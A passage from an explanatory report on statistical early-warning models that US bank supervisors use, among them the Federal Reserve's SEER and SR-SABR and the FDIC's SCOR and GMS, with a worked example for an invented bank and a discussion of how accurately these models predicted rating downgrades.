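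The weights also depend heavily on the period. With the 1995–96 weights, the healthy bank's probability falls from 12 percent to 2 percent, and the troubled bank's from 67 percent to 26 percent. The banks' accounts are the same in both cases, but downgrades had become much rarer by the later period. Anyone still using the 1990–91 weights in 1995 would have greatly overestimated most banks' risk of a downgrade, but might still have ranked the banks in roughly the right order, which is enough for supervisors deciding where to look first. This helps explain how SEER's risk rank model could remain useful with weights from 1991.

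In tests on later data, the downgrade model ranked sound banks only slightly better than SEER did. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that it would add little in calm times but might be more useful at the start of a downturn, when downgrades are common and failures are still rare.

### SR-SABR: a number and a letter

In 2004 the Federal Reserve set up a working group to improve on SEER, because new laws, financial innovation and changing business practices had altered what banks did. The result was SR-SABR, the Supervision and Regulation Statistical Assessment of Bank Risk. The Federal Reserve's *Enhancements to the System's Off-Site Bank Surveillance Program* (2006), a letter to its supervisory staff, announced that SR-SABR would replace SEER beginning with the Call Reports for 31 December 2005. It has three component models:

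- **Adverse change, sound banks:** the probability that a bank rated 1 or 2 would receive a downgrade if examiners visited within the next quarter.
- **Adverse change, unsatisfactory banks:** the same kind of probability for banks rated 3, 4 or 5. A bank rated 5 cannot fall any further, so for these banks another 5 counts as an adverse change.
- **Viability:** the probability that a bank will fail or become critically short of capital within two years. This is SEER's failure model, which the Federal Reserve kept. It has 11 inputs and weights based on the bank failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

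The Federal Reserve thus began predicting downgrades, as Gilbert and colleagues had, but over a much shorter horizon. Because the model predicts the result of an examination in the next quarter, analysts do not have to wait two years for the labels, and the prediction does not depend on when examiners are due. The drawback is that it can miss risks that will not affect a bank's rating for another year or more.

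The two adverse change models use seven figures from the Call Report and seven "supervisory variables", all of which had helped to explain adverse ratings over the previous three years. The Federal Reserve keeps more detailed documentation on an internal website, so outsiders cannot follow the calculation of a bank's SR-SABR grade as they can with the published St. Louis weights.

A bank's SR-SABR rating consists of a number and a letter. The number is its current composite rating, and the letter (A, B, C, D or F) shows how strong the bank looks compared with others in its class. Banks rated 1 and 2 form a single class, while ratings 3, 4 and 5 each have their own. A rating of 1F means that examiners gave the bank the best possible composite, but its current figures and other supervisory information place it among the weakest of the banks rated 1 or 2. A bank rated 4A looks strong only compared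 with other banks rated 4.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, each bank gets one letter for adverse change and another for viability, and the worse letter counts. For example, a bank rated 2 that gets a B for adverse change and a D for viability is a 2D. Using the worse letter prevents a good result from one model from hiding a bad result from the other, though it probably produces more false alarms than averaging the two would.

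Grading banks against one another could bring back a weakness of the old Uniform Bank Surveillance Screen. If the letter grades depend on a bank's rank within its class rather than on a fixed probability, they will change little when all the banks in the class deteriorate together. Supervisors would then also need to look at the underlying probabilities.

### What the Federal Reserve uses now

The Federal Reserve still uses SR-SABR for state member banks, now as part of a broader surveillance programme that replaced the letter introducing it (Federal Reserve, 2015). The programme added a similar model, HC-SABR, for the holding companies that own banks. It also introduced the Outlier Metrics, which classify particular kinds of risk at each institution as low, moderate or high. These are meant to detect risk-taking before it weakens a bank's finances, and the Federal Reserve's *Bank Exams Tailored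 to Risk (BETR)* (2019) uses some of them to set how closely examiners should look at each area.

The Federal Reserve still lists the 2015 letter among its policies on surveillance. A section of the February 2026 examination manual, dated April 2020, describes SR-SABR as the source of the watch list's grades. It says that surveillance algorithms now range from simple rules to machine learning, but describes SR-SABR only as an "early-warning model".

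The manual gives no date for the weights behind the viability grade. In 2006 they were still based on bank failures from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Hundreds more banks have failed since, most of them after the 2008 financial crisis, so the Federal Reserve has had enough new cases to refit the model.

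## The FDIC's statistical rating worked through for one bank

The Federal Reserve keeps the details of SR-SABR on an internal website, but the FDIC has published a fairly full account of its own model, the Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating (SCOR). *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003), written by FDIC staff, explains how the agency built the model and gives its results for an invented bank. SCOR's purpose was to find banks rated 1 or 2 that were likely to get a 3 or worse at their next examination.

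### CAEL, the system SCOR replaced

In 1977 the FDIC began checking each bank's ratios against 12 fixed benchmarks. The tests flagged far too many banks. In the first quarter of 1984, 2,758 of about 7,400 banks received a top-priority flag. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* describes the replacement, CAEL (capital, asset quality, earnings and liquidity), which the agency first used on the December 1985 Call Reports. CAEL had no grade for management because no financial ratio measures it directly.

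CAEL was an expert system, a set of rules meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. Experienced examiners chose its 19 ratios, and analysts decided how much weight to give each. The system compared a bank's ratios with those of banks of similar size, graded the bank on each of the four components, and combined the grades into a composite between 0.50 and 5.49. A composite between 1.5 and 2.5 corresponded to an examination rating of 2.

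Every quarter the FDIC adjusted the component grades so that their distribution matched the previous year's examination ratings. This kept CAEL in line with examiners, but CAEL, like the Federal Reserve's old screen, could be slow to show a decline that affected most banks at once. That may be one reason why SCOR, by Collier and colleagues' estimate, would have flagged many more banks than CAEL in the recession of 1991 and 1992.

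By then there was evidence that a statistical model could do better than CAEL. The FDIC compared CAEL with FIMS, the Federal Reserve's first statistical system, for the period from December 1989 to March 1992. Examiners went on to downgrade 61 percent of the banks that FIMS flagged and 51 percent of those that CAEL flagged. FIMS also identified more of the downgrades, 41 percent compared with 34 percent for CAEL.

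CAEL's weighting was also so complicated that examiners often could not tell which ratios had produced a poor grade. The FDIC switched to SCOR in 1998, according to *Statistical CAMELS Offsite Rating Review Program for FDIC-Supervised Banks* (2002), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. SCOR was more accurate than CAEL in almost every period the FDIC tested, though in good years it still missed most downgrades.

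### Matching ratings to earlier Call Reports

Suppose the FDIC wants to use the Call Reports for 30 June 2003 to forecast the ratings examiners will give over the next year. It starts with the reports for 30 June 2002 and the ratings examiners gave between July 2002 and June 2003. It calculates the weights that best relate the 2002 ratios to those ratings, then applies the weights to the June 2003 ratios.

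Three months later, the FDIC moves all the dates forward by a quarter and calculates new weights. The June 2003 forecasts use no data from before June 2002, whereas SEER's failure model still used its 1991 weights a decade later. Collier and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to read examiners' minds, because it identifies the ratios that seem to have mattered most to examiners over the past year.

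The median SCOR rating worsened from 1.52 in 1998 to 1.71 at the end of 2001. To find out why, Collier and colleagues applied the 1998 weights to the 2001 figures and the 2001 weights to the 1998 figures. Only about half of the deterioration came from changes in the banks' ratios, and the rest came from changes in the weights. The weights may have changed because examiners had grown more worried about matters the ratios do not measure, such as lending standards.

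SCOR is a type of logit, so it starts with a weighted sum of the bank's ratios:

s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂

Here the β's are the fitted weights, and a higher score means a weaker bank. The score then gives the probability of each grade or anything worse:

P(grade k or worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − cₖ))

Each step down the scale, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on, has its own cut-off, cₖ. This is an ordered logit. It needs only one score because it treats the grades as steps along a single scale, whereas the multinomial logit described earlier calculates a separate score for each grade.

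The FDIC uses a stepwise procedure to decide which ratios to keep each quarter. The procedure drops any ratio whose relationship with the ratings is too inconsistent to be statistically significant. It may also drop one of two ratios that closely rise and fall together, since the second adds little information. It usually removes only a few minor ratios.

A Call Report has so many lines that some will correlate with the ratings by chance, and the procedure cannot distinguish these from relationships that make sense. Collier and colleagues give the example of a bank's share of left-handed tellers, which might happen to correlate with its rating but would be a foolish basis for a forecast. They therefore chose candidate ratios from research on bank failures and conversations with examiners, then tested them. Loan growth and average salaries were among the measures that did not consistently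 improve the forecasts.

### The 12 ratios

The final version uses 12 figures, all as percentages of the bank's total assets.

| Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Equity | The owners' stake, which absorbs losses |
| Loan-loss reserves | Money set aside for loans that may go bad |
| Loans 30–89 days late | Early repayment problems |
| Loans 90 or more days late | More serious repayment problems |
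| Nonaccrual loans | Loans on which the bank has stopped counting interest as income |
| Other real estate | Mostly property the bank has taken over from borrowers |
| Charge-offs* | Loans the bank has written off |
| Provisions for losses* | Additions to the loss reserves, which reduce income |
| Income before tax and extraordinary items* | Profit from ordinary business |
| Volatile liabilities | Funding that may leave quickly, such as large certificates of deposit |
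| Liquid assets | Cash and assets the bank can sell easily |
| Loans and long-term securities | Money tied up for longer |

The three items with an asterisk are totals for the past four quarters, and the others are balances at the end of the quarter. When two banks merge, the FDIC adds their earlier figures together, because otherwise one bank's income for the year would be compared with the assets of both.

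### One bank's forecast

The invented bank has plenty of capital, with equity at 13.59 percent of assets. But its late and nonaccrual loans come to 4.63 percent of assets, and its income before tax is only 0.10 percent of assets. The table shows SCOR's forecast for the bank's next examination.

| Rating | Probability | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 1.100 |
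| 3 | 36.5% | 1.095 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **2.443** |

The total in the last column is the bank's expected rating, which the FDIC calls its SCOR rating: 2.44. If the bank now has a 1 or a 2, the probability of a downgrade is the sum of the probabilities for 3, 4 and 5:

36.5% + 4.9% + 0.4% = 41.8%

In 2003 the FDIC flagged any bank with a downgrade probability of 35 percent or more, so it would have flagged this one. The flag means the risk is high enough for the bank's case manager, the FDIC employee responsible for following it, to review its condition. SCOR is not predicting a downgrade, because the most likely rating is still a 2 and the expected rating also rounds to 2.

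### Why the threshold rose from 30 to 35 percent

The FDIC first set the threshold at 30 percent. By 2001 the economy was weakening, more banks had poor forecasts, and case managers had too many reviews to do, so the FDIC raised the threshold to 35 percent. Collier and colleagues note that the agency could easily change it again if a recession overwhelmed the reviewers.

In principle, the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the FDIC misses a deteriorating bank, it will be slow to step up supervision. If it flags a sound bank, it wastes a case manager's time, and too many false alarms make case managers less conscientious about their reviews.

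A 35 percent threshold looks high on a rough calculation that counts only the staff time spent on reviews. Among banks with a 35 percent chance of a downgrade, staff would do about three reviews for each downgrade found. Leaving banks below the threshold unreviewed therefore makes sense only if an early warning is worth no more than about three reviews. The inspector general's 2002 audit found that a review took one or two days, so three would take three to six days. An early warning about a failing bank could be worth far more than that, though it is worth much less if the case manager already knows about the problem. The threshold seems to reflect how many reviews the staff could manage rather than how many would have been worthwhile.

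Raising the threshold in a downturn also changes what being on the list means. A bank with a 32 percent chance of a downgrade would have received a review under the old threshold but not under the new one. Supervisors who compare the length of the list from year to year need to allow for this.

### Finding out what is wrong with the bank

To help a case manager understand what caused a downgrade probability of 41.8 percent, SCOR compares the bank with a typical bank rated 2. Each of the typical bank's ratios is the median among all the banks that examiners rated 2 in the past year. The FDIC uses medians because a few extreme banks can distort an average. If 99 banks have capital of 9 percent and one has 90 percent, the average is 9.81 percent but the median is 9 percent.

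The next step is to work out how much of the gap between the two banks' scores comes from each ratio:

contribution of ratio i = 100 × βᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) / (s − s₂)

Here xᵢ is the bank's ratio and mᵢ is the typical bank's, while s and s₂ are the two banks' scores. These percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding. The FDIC calls them "weights", but they are different from the fitted weights, the β's.

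| Ratio | Typical bank rated 2 | Invented bank | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | 1.38% | 0.10% | 29.13% |
| Nonaccrual loans | 0.23% | 1.51% | 28.05% |
| Loans 30–89 days late | 0.75% | 2.23% | 18.56% |
| Loans 90+ days late | 0.10% | 0.89% | 10.27% |
| Other real estate | 0.00% | 0.45% | 9.31% |
| Volatile liabilities | 14.13% | 25.31% | 5.24% |
| Charge-offs | 0.13% | 1.18% | 4.66% |
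| Liquid assets | 32.34% | 28.16% | 1.95% |
| Loan-loss reserves | 0.80% | 1.31% | 0 |
| Provisions for losses | 0.18% | 1.28% | 0 |
| Loans and long-term securities | 71.29% | 68.79% | 0 |
| Equity | 9.31% | 13.59% | −7.16% |
| **SCOR rating** | **1.60** | **2.44** | |

Late loans, nonaccrual loans and repossessed property together account for about two-thirds of the gap, and low income for most of the rest, so the case manager should start with the loans. The bank has more capital than the typical bank, which improves its forecast, so equity's contribution is negative. But in this example, one percentage point of nonaccrual loans affects the score about 13 times as much as one percentage point of capital, so the extra capital does little to offset the bad loans.

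A case manager should not take a weight of zero to mean that a figure is harmless. The invented bank's provisions are seven times the typical bank's, yet they contribute nothing because the stepwise procedure gave them a weight of zero. Large provisions may reflect bad loans or cautious managers, so they may have no consistent relationship with ratings. Another ratio may also capture the same problem. Banks deduct provisions from income, for instance, so part of their effect may already appear as low income.

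The published figures also show roughly how much the forecast depends on each problem. Working backwards through the ordered logit gives the typical bank about a 3 percent chance of a downgrade. If the invented bank had the typical bank's income and nothing else changed, its chance would fall from 42 to about 22 percent. If only its nonaccrual loans matched the typical bank's, its chance would fall to about 23 percent. Either change would have kept the bank off the list. If only its capital matched the typical bank's, its chance would rise to about 47 percent.

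SCOR also uses the 12 ratios to forecast each of the six component grades, including management, which CAEL left out. These forecasts give the case manager another sign of where the bank is weak.

### Why the FDIC dropped dividends

An earlier version of SCOR used 13 ratios, including one for the dividends a bank paid its owners. Collier and colleagues removed it because supervisors commonly restrict dividends at troubled banks to keep capital in them. Low dividends were therefore often the result of problems supervisors already knew about, and didn't help them find new ones.

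Suppose supervisors find bad loans at a bank, rate it 4 and stop its dividends. At the next examination it gets another 4. In the data, low dividends come before a poor rating, so a model fitted to the data would count them as a warning sign. If the FDIC applied that model to a sound bank that was keeping its profits to open new branches, the low dividends would make the bank look riskier than it was.

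The FDIC also replaced net income with income before tax. More and more banks had adopted a legal form that exempted them from corporate income tax, which made their net income look better than that of equally profitable banks that paid it. The 12-ratio version was at least as accurate as the old one.

SCOR leaves out the bank's previous rating too, although SEER's rating model and the St. Louis downgrade model used information from the last examination. Collier and colleagues accept that the current rating is the best single predictor of the next one, since nearly all banks rated 2 are rated 2 again. But the FDIC is looking for the exceptions, and examiners distrusted a model that mostly forecast no change. In tests on recent years, versions that included the previous rating were slightly worse at predicting downgrades, but the difference was not statistically significant.

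The drawback of leaving out the rating is that SCOR doesn't account for lasting problems, such as weak internal controls, that examiners found at the last visit. Because accuracy is so similar either way, the better argument for leaving the rating out is that it makes SCOR a separate check on examiners. A disagreement between the two would be less informative if the forecast already included the examiners' last opinion.

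### Banks that grow quickly

Rapid growth can make a bank's ratios look better than they should. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $2 million in late loans, a ratio of 2 percent. It then doubles in size by making new loans to many untested borrowers. Almost none of these loans have had time to go bad, so late loans stay at about $2 million while the ratio falls to about 1 percent, which makes the bank look safer.

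To deal with this, the FDIC uses a second version of SCOR, called SCOR-Lag, which adjusts the ratios of fast-growing banks. The name suggests that it measures current problems against an earlier, smaller balance sheet.

The Growth Monitoring System (GMS), which the FDIC developed in the mid-1980s, uses growth as the warning sign. A bank that expands quickly may have relaxed its lending standards or come to rely on funding that can be withdrawn at short notice, and the losses may not appear for years. As the FDIC described it in the 1990s, GMS ranked each bank against similar banks on five measures and combined its percentile ranks into a score. The table shows the FDIC's example. A percentile of 98 means the bank ranked above 98 percent of its peers.

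| Measure | Growth percentile (weight 0.60) | Level percentile (weight 0.40) | Subtotal | Final weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 98 | – | 58.8 | 0.67 | 39.4 |
| Total loans | 99 | – | 59.4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Loans and long-term securities / assets | 98 | 82 | 91.6 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| Volatile liabilities / assets | 96 | 86 | 92.0 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| Equity / assets | 98 | 85 | 92.8 | 0.11 | 10.2 |
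| **GMS score** | | | | | **69.8** |

The highest possible score with these weights is about 73, so this bank is close to the top. Among banks whose assets and loans had grown by at least 5 percent in the quarter, the FDIC flagged those with scores in the top few percent.

GMS predicts failures further ahead than SCOR does. The FDIC used it to score banks on their December 1984 figures and then tracked which ones failed. The tenth of banks with the highest scores accounted for only 8 percent of failures in the first year but 21 percent in the third. The tenth with the lowest scores accounted for 39 percent of first-year failures, probably because banks about to fail have usually stopped growing.

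The weights in the example are harder to defend. Growth in total assets provides more than half of the points, while growth in loans provides none. But when FDIC researchers fitted a logit to downgrades three years later, loan growth was significantly related to downgrades and asset growth was not. The researchers could not find out how the original weights had been chosen, because the user manual did not explain it.

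### The review list since 2003

The FDIC uses SCOR, SCOR-Lag and GMS to produce the Offsite Review List, a quarterly list of banks rated 1 or 2 that its case managers must review. The FDIC OIG's *FDIC's Controls Related to the Offsite Review List* (2009) gives the rules at the time of the financial crisis. A bank went on the list if SCOR or SCOR-Lag put its downgrade probability at 35 percent or more, or if GMS placed it in the 98th percentile or higher. The list grew from 161 banks in March 2006 to 842 in March 2008.

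The same audit found that the FDIC had not updated SCOR's assumptions and methods since 2003. The FDIC recalculated the weights every quarter, but new weights cannot make up for a ratio missing from the model.

A decade later the FDIC was still using all three models. The FDIC OIG's *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019) describes the programme in detail. It covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets, including those supervised mainly by other agencies. The threshold for SCOR and SCOR-Lag had risen to 50 percent, and the FDIC could still adjust it to control how many banks were listed. GMS still flagged banks at or above the 98th percentile, now described as those most at risk of a downgrade within three years.

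At a 50 percent threshold, SCOR would no longer flag the invented bank, because the bank's downgrade probability is 41.8 percent. That is still about 14 times the probability for the typical bank rated 2. The bank could then come to a case manager's attention only by another route.

The FDIC's regional offices can also add banks because of local risks, as the Dallas office did with lenders to the oil and gas industry. A supplemental list covers risks that the three models may miss, including exposure to rising interest rates, weak liquidity and asset growth of more than 15 percent in a quarter. Case managers can also consult the Real Estate Stress Test, which projects what a bank's rating would be if property markets collapsed as they did in New England in the early 1990s, and a tool that screens for characteristics associated with fraud.

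In 2019 the FDIC told its inspector general that it was exploring machine learning for its early warning models. It is not clear whether that work has changed how the agency draws up the list. The FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2025), on a Philadelphia bank that failed in April 2024, confirms that the agency still conducts off-site reviews between examinations as a bank's risks require.

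## Missed downgrades and false alarms: how accurate the models were

FDIC staff tested SCOR by running it on old Call Reports and comparing its flags with what examiners later did. Collier and colleagues report the results for Call Reports from 1986 to 2002. They counted examinations that took place four to six months after the date of the report, by which time supervisors would have had the forecast. The table combines all 17 years, with each bank counted once per examination and every bank assumed to have been rated 1 or 2 beforehand.

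| | Downgraded | Stayed sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 3,196 | 5,426 | 8,622 |
| **Not flagged** | 3,966 | 113,917 | 117,883 |
| **Total** | 7,162 | 119,343 | 126,505 |

### Three measures and a confusing name

Three percentages from this table matter to supervisors:

- **Share caught:** of the banks that examiners downgraded, the percentage that SCOR had flagged. This is 3,196 out of 7,162, or 45 percent.
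- **Share correct:** of the banks that SCOR flagged, the percentage that examiners downgraded. This is 3,196 out of 8,622, or 37 percent.
- **False alarm rate:** of the banks that stayed sound, the percentage that SCOR flagged. This is 5,426 out of 119,343, or 4.5 percent.

The last two are easy to mix up. SCOR's flags were wrong 63 percent of the time, yet fewer than one sound bank in 20 received one. Both figures count the same 5,426 mistakes, but the false alarm rate is much lower because it divides them by the number of sound banks, which is far larger than the number of flags.

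Research papers use "Type II error" for two different measures of false alarms. The FDIC divides the number of false alarms by the number of flagged banks, which gives SCOR a Type II error of 63 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the OCC usually divide it by the number of banks that stayed sound, which gives SCOR 4.5 percent. SCOR's 63 percent looks much worse than a Federal Reserve model's 20 percent, but the comparable figure for SCOR is 4.5 percent. "Type I error" is less confusing because it normally means the percentage of downgrades that a model missed.

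Specialists also make mistakes with these error rates. Collier and colleagues write that flagging every bank would produce a Type II error of 100 percent, but by their own definition it would be about 94 percent, because about 6 percent of the flagged banks would later be downgraded. In the notes under their charts, Gilbert and colleagues divide both kinds of error by the total number of sound banks at the outset, which does not fit the paper's explanation of how the charts work.

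### SCOR in bad years and good ones

The totals hide a large change over time.

| Call Report year | Banks downgraded | Banks flagged | Share caught | Share correct | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 16.1% | 27.8% | 73% | 42% | 19.2% |
| 1990 | 12.6% | 13.9% | 55% | 50% | 8.0% |
| 1995 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 2001 | 4.7% | 3.0% | 18% | 29% | 2.2% |
| **1986–1992** | **9.8%** | **14.1%** | **57%** | **39%** | **9.4%** |
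| **1993–2002** | **2.8%** | **1.8%** | **16%** | **25%** | **1.4%** |

SCOR caught the most downgrades in 1986, a terrible year for banks. From 1993 onwards it missed about five in every six, and three-quarters of its flags were wrong. (Collier and colleagues put the share correct since 1993 at 27 percent in their text, but the yearly counts in their table give 25 percent.)

A model can be useful even if three in four of its flags are wrong, provided the event it predicts is rare. Of every 1,000 banks in the later period, examiners downgraded about 28. SCOR flagged about 18 banks, including four or five of those 28. A random list of 18 banks would have included an average of half a downgrade, so SCOR did about nine times as well as chance. It still missed about 23 or 24 downgrades.

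The ninefold figure doesn't show that SCOR improved after 1986, when it was only 2.6 times as good as a random list but caught far more downgrades. In 1986, 16 percent of banks were heading for a downgrade, so even a perfect list would have been only about six times as good as a random one. In the later period, a perfect list would have been 35 times as good.

Overall accuracy, the percentage of all banks classified correctly, is an even worse measure. For 1993 to 2002, SCOR scored 96.3 percent, but a supervisor who never flagged any bank would have scored 97.2 percent.

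Collier and colleagues attribute the decline after 1992 to examiners being more likely in good times to downgrade a bank for poor policies and procedures, which may not show in its ratios. That probably explains part of the decline, but the table suggests another cause. SCOR flagged 28 percent of the examined banks in 1986 and about 1 percent in 1995. If the test used the same probability threshold throughout, far fewer banks would have reached it in good years, and a short list can't catch many downgrades however well the model ranks the banks. Judging the ranking separately from the length of the list requires testing lists of every length.

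### Power curves

Gilbert and colleagues measured the accuracy of the Federal Reserve's models with a chart called a power curve. They ranked the sound banks from riskiest to safest and flagged them in that order, one at a time. After each flag, they recorded the percentage of downgrades still missed and the false alarm rate.

Suppose a model ranks ten banks by risk, and examiners later downgrade the ones ranked first and fourth. Before flagging any banks, the supervisor has missed 100 percent of the downgrades and raised no false alarms. The supervisor then flags the banks in order of rank. The first flag is right, so the percentage missed falls to 50. The next two are wrong, so two of the eight sound banks have been flagged and the false alarm rate is 25 percent. The fourth flag is right, and the percentage missed falls to zero.

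On a chart with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the missed downgrade rate on the vertical axis, the area under this curve is 25 percent of the width times 50 percent of the height, or 12.5 percent of the chart. The area is zero for a perfect ranking and averages 50 percent for a random one. It equals one minus the AUC, so an area of 20 percent is an AUC of 0.80.

The St. Louis tests covered six overlapping two-year windows, from 1992–93 to 1997–98. The experimental downgrade model and SEER's risk rank model, which predicts failure, have results for all six. SEER's rating model has results only for the last four because its estimates were not available for the earlier years, so the fairest comparison of the three models uses those four windows.

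| Ranking | Mean area, all available windows | Mean area, four shared windows | Average share caught at false alarm rates up to 20%, shared windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade model | 19.6% | 18.5% | 45% |
| SEER risk rank model | 23.2% | 22.9% | 40% |
| SEER rating model | 20.9% | 20.9% | 41% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 10% |

All three models were much more accurate than chance, and the differences between them were small. Accuracy varied about as much between years as between models. The risk rank model's area, for example, ranged from 19.1 percent for 1996–97 to 26.6 percent for 1994–95. That model was the least accurate on average, but its weights, which were fitted to failures up to 1991, still ranked banks surprisingly well by their risk of a downgrade in 1998.

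The last column is closer to how supervisors work, because they cannot follow up on a list that includes half the country's banks. Even a 20 percent false alarm rate is a lenient limit, since it means about 1,600 needless reviews if there are 8,000 sound banks. Within that limit, the models caught a little under half of the downgrades on average, and the best and worst were about five percentage points apart.

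Gilbert and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results. Choosing a new set of ratios for the downgrade model each year made almost no difference. Shortening the forecast to a single quarter helped, cutting the mean areas to 15.3 percent for the downgrade model, 20.0 percent for the risk rank model and 16.4 percent for the rating model. However, a shorter forecast gives supervisors less time to act.

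### A statistical model against expert screens

Since the models perform so similarly, a few sensible warning thresholds might do just as well. Whalen (2005), in *A Hazard Model of CAMELS Downgrades of Low-Risk Community Banks*, tested this possibility at the OCC on national banks with at most $1 billion in assets.

Whalen used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A probit or logit asks whether a bank will be downgraded within a fixed period. A hazard model also uses the timing, and it can learn from banks that disappeared partway through, for example in a merger. Its basic equation is:

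h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

Here h(t) is the risk of a downgrade at time t for a bank that has avoided one until then. The baseline risk, h₀(t), is the same for all banks, and each bank's own figures scale it up or down. In the version fitted to year-end 1997 figures, each extra percentage point of equity cuts the risk by about 17 percent, and a management grade worse than the composite multiplies it by 2.3. That multiple was 4.9 in the next year's version and 2.0 in the one after, so the individual weights were not very stable.

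A bank's probability of getting through all eight quarters without a downgrade is the baseline probability raised to the power of the bank's risk multiple. If a bank at baseline risk has a 97 percent chance, a bank with twice the risk has a 0.97², or 94 percent, chance, and one with ten times the risk has a 0.97¹⁰, or 74 percent, chance.

The rival method was Canary, the OCC's set of screens. It gave a bank one point for each of 15 ratios that was on the wrong side of a threshold that experts had chosen. A second version gave the point only if the ratio had also been worsening quickly. Many banks tied, so Whalen used SCOR's forecasts to break the ties.

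Whalen applied both methods to figures for the end of 2001. Examiners downgraded 81 of the 1,637 banks between April 2002 and March 2004. The table shows how many of the 81 were on lists of the 300 and 500 riskiest banks.

| Ranking | Caught by a list of 300 | Caught by a list of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard model, 1997 version | 50 (62%) | 58 (72%) |
| Hazard model, 1998 version | 48 (59%) | 56 (69%) |
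| Hazard model, 1999 version | 49 (60%) | 59 (73%) |
| Canary, all points | 27 (33%) | 47 (58%) |
| Canary, points with rapid change | 23 (28%) | 46 (57%) |
| Random list, on average | 15 (18%) | 25 (31%) |

If the OCC had reviewed 300 banks, it would have caught nearly twice as many downgrades with the hazard model as with the better version of Canary. Even so, only one in six banks on the hazard model's list was downgraded during the test period. Some of the warnings that the test counted as false alarms were correct but early. Examiners downgraded another 22 banks in the nine months after the test ended, and 12 of them were on the 1997 version's list of 400.

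Part of the gap between the methods must come from their inputs. None of Canary's 15 ratios measured late loans. They measured things like loan growth, reliance on unstable funding and exposure to interest rates, which indicate risk-taking more than losses. The hazard model included late loans and the management grade from the last examination. Screens with the same information as the hazard model might have done better, so the test does not show how much the statistical weights themselves improved accuracy.

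An earlier St. Louis test by Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, published in 1999, provides better evidence on that, since it gave both methods the same 14 ratios. According to Whalen's summary, supervisors would have had to examine 18 percent of the banks rated 2 to find half of the coming downgrades if they used the model, and about 31 percent if they used the best single ratio. The most useful ratio also changed from year to year, so supervisors would not have known in advance which one to trust.

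### Whether more complicated models do better

Weighting several ratios may work better than using one, but two tests at the Federal Reserve suggest that adding more ratios and more complex mathematics does not improve results further, though neither test is conclusive.

In *Early warning models for bank supervision* (2003), Jagtiani, Kolari and colleagues used three models to predict which banks' capital would fall below 5.5 percent of assets within a year. They fitted the models to 477 banks in 1989 and tested them on 499 banks in 1990, all with assets of between $300 million and $1 billion.

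The first model was a logit with two inputs, the bank's capital ratio a year earlier and the recent change in that ratio. The second was a logit that began with 42 possible inputs and kept 16. The third, trait recognition, came from earthquake research and oil exploration. It sorted each of the 42 inputs into low, medium or high and identified combinations, called traits, that were common among weak banks and rare among strong ones, or the reverse. It then classified each bank by how many good and bad traits it had.

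| Model | Caught, out of 38 | False alarm rate | Share correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input logit | 30 (79%) | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 16-input logit | 9 (24%) | 12% | 14% | 83% |
| Trait recognition | 20 (53%) | 21% | 17% | 77% |

The simplest model caught a much larger share of the downgraded banks than the others did, and a much larger share of its flags were correct. The 16-input logit had the best overall accuracy even though it missed 29 of the 38 downgraded banks, which is another reason to ignore that measure. A model that flagged no banks would have been 92 percent accurate.

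Trait recognition caught 24 of 26 weak banks, with no false alarms, on the 1989 data used to build it. A year later, it missed nearly half of the weak banks. This is overfitting, which happens because a flexible method with dozens of inputs and only 26 examples of weak banks will find patterns that occurred by chance that year. The 16-input logit may have had the same problem.

The win for simplicity is less surprising than it looks, because the outcome was a low capital ratio and the simple model's main input was last year's capital ratio. Banks close to the line are the likeliest to cross it. A downgrade depends on many more things, so a two-input model of downgrades would probably not do so well. Jagtiani and colleagues also note that they tested the models only in a recession. (Readers of the paper should beware of its labels. It calls missed banks "false positives" and false alarms "false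 negatives", the reverse of normal usage.)

Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019), in *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, used far more data, with 315,771 quarterly observations of about 6,000 national banks between 1984 and 2015. They compared a standard logit with four kinds of discriminant analysis, a method that models the typical ratios of weak and sound banks and classifies each bank by which group it resembles more. The simplest kind uses bell curves with the same spread for both groups. The others allow different spreads, several bell curves per group, or effects that vary with the level of the ratio.

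The AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, with the logit near the middle. Gaul and colleagues warned that these figures make all the models look better than they are, since much of the area under the curve comes from lists of flagged banks that are too long to use. At false alarm rates between 1 and 2 percent, the logit caught 39 percent of the weak banks, the most flexible discriminant model caught 38 percent, and a combination of all five forecasts caught 42 percent. They concluded that the logit was adequate and that the small gain from combining forecasts might not justify the cost.

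These results look better than SCOR's, which caught 16 percent at a false alarm rate of 1.4 percent after 1992, but Gaul and colleagues set an easier task. They predicted whether a bank would hold a 3, 4 or 5 at some point in the next year, and they included banks that already held one. Such banks often have visibly bad figures and tend to keep their poor ratings, so they are easier to identify than sound banks that are about to be downgraded.

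Gaul and colleagues also show that the error rates depend heavily on how bad a missed weak bank is assumed to be compared with a false alarm. They assumed it was ten times as bad, an admittedly arbitrary figure. The best threshold for the logit was then a probability of 11.5 percent, a third of the 35 percent the FDIC used in 2003. At that threshold the logit missed 27 percent of weak banks on average, though far more just before the 2008 crisis, and wrongly flagged 27 percent of sound ones. No supervisor could thoroughly review that many banks every quarter, but a quick automated check might be feasible.

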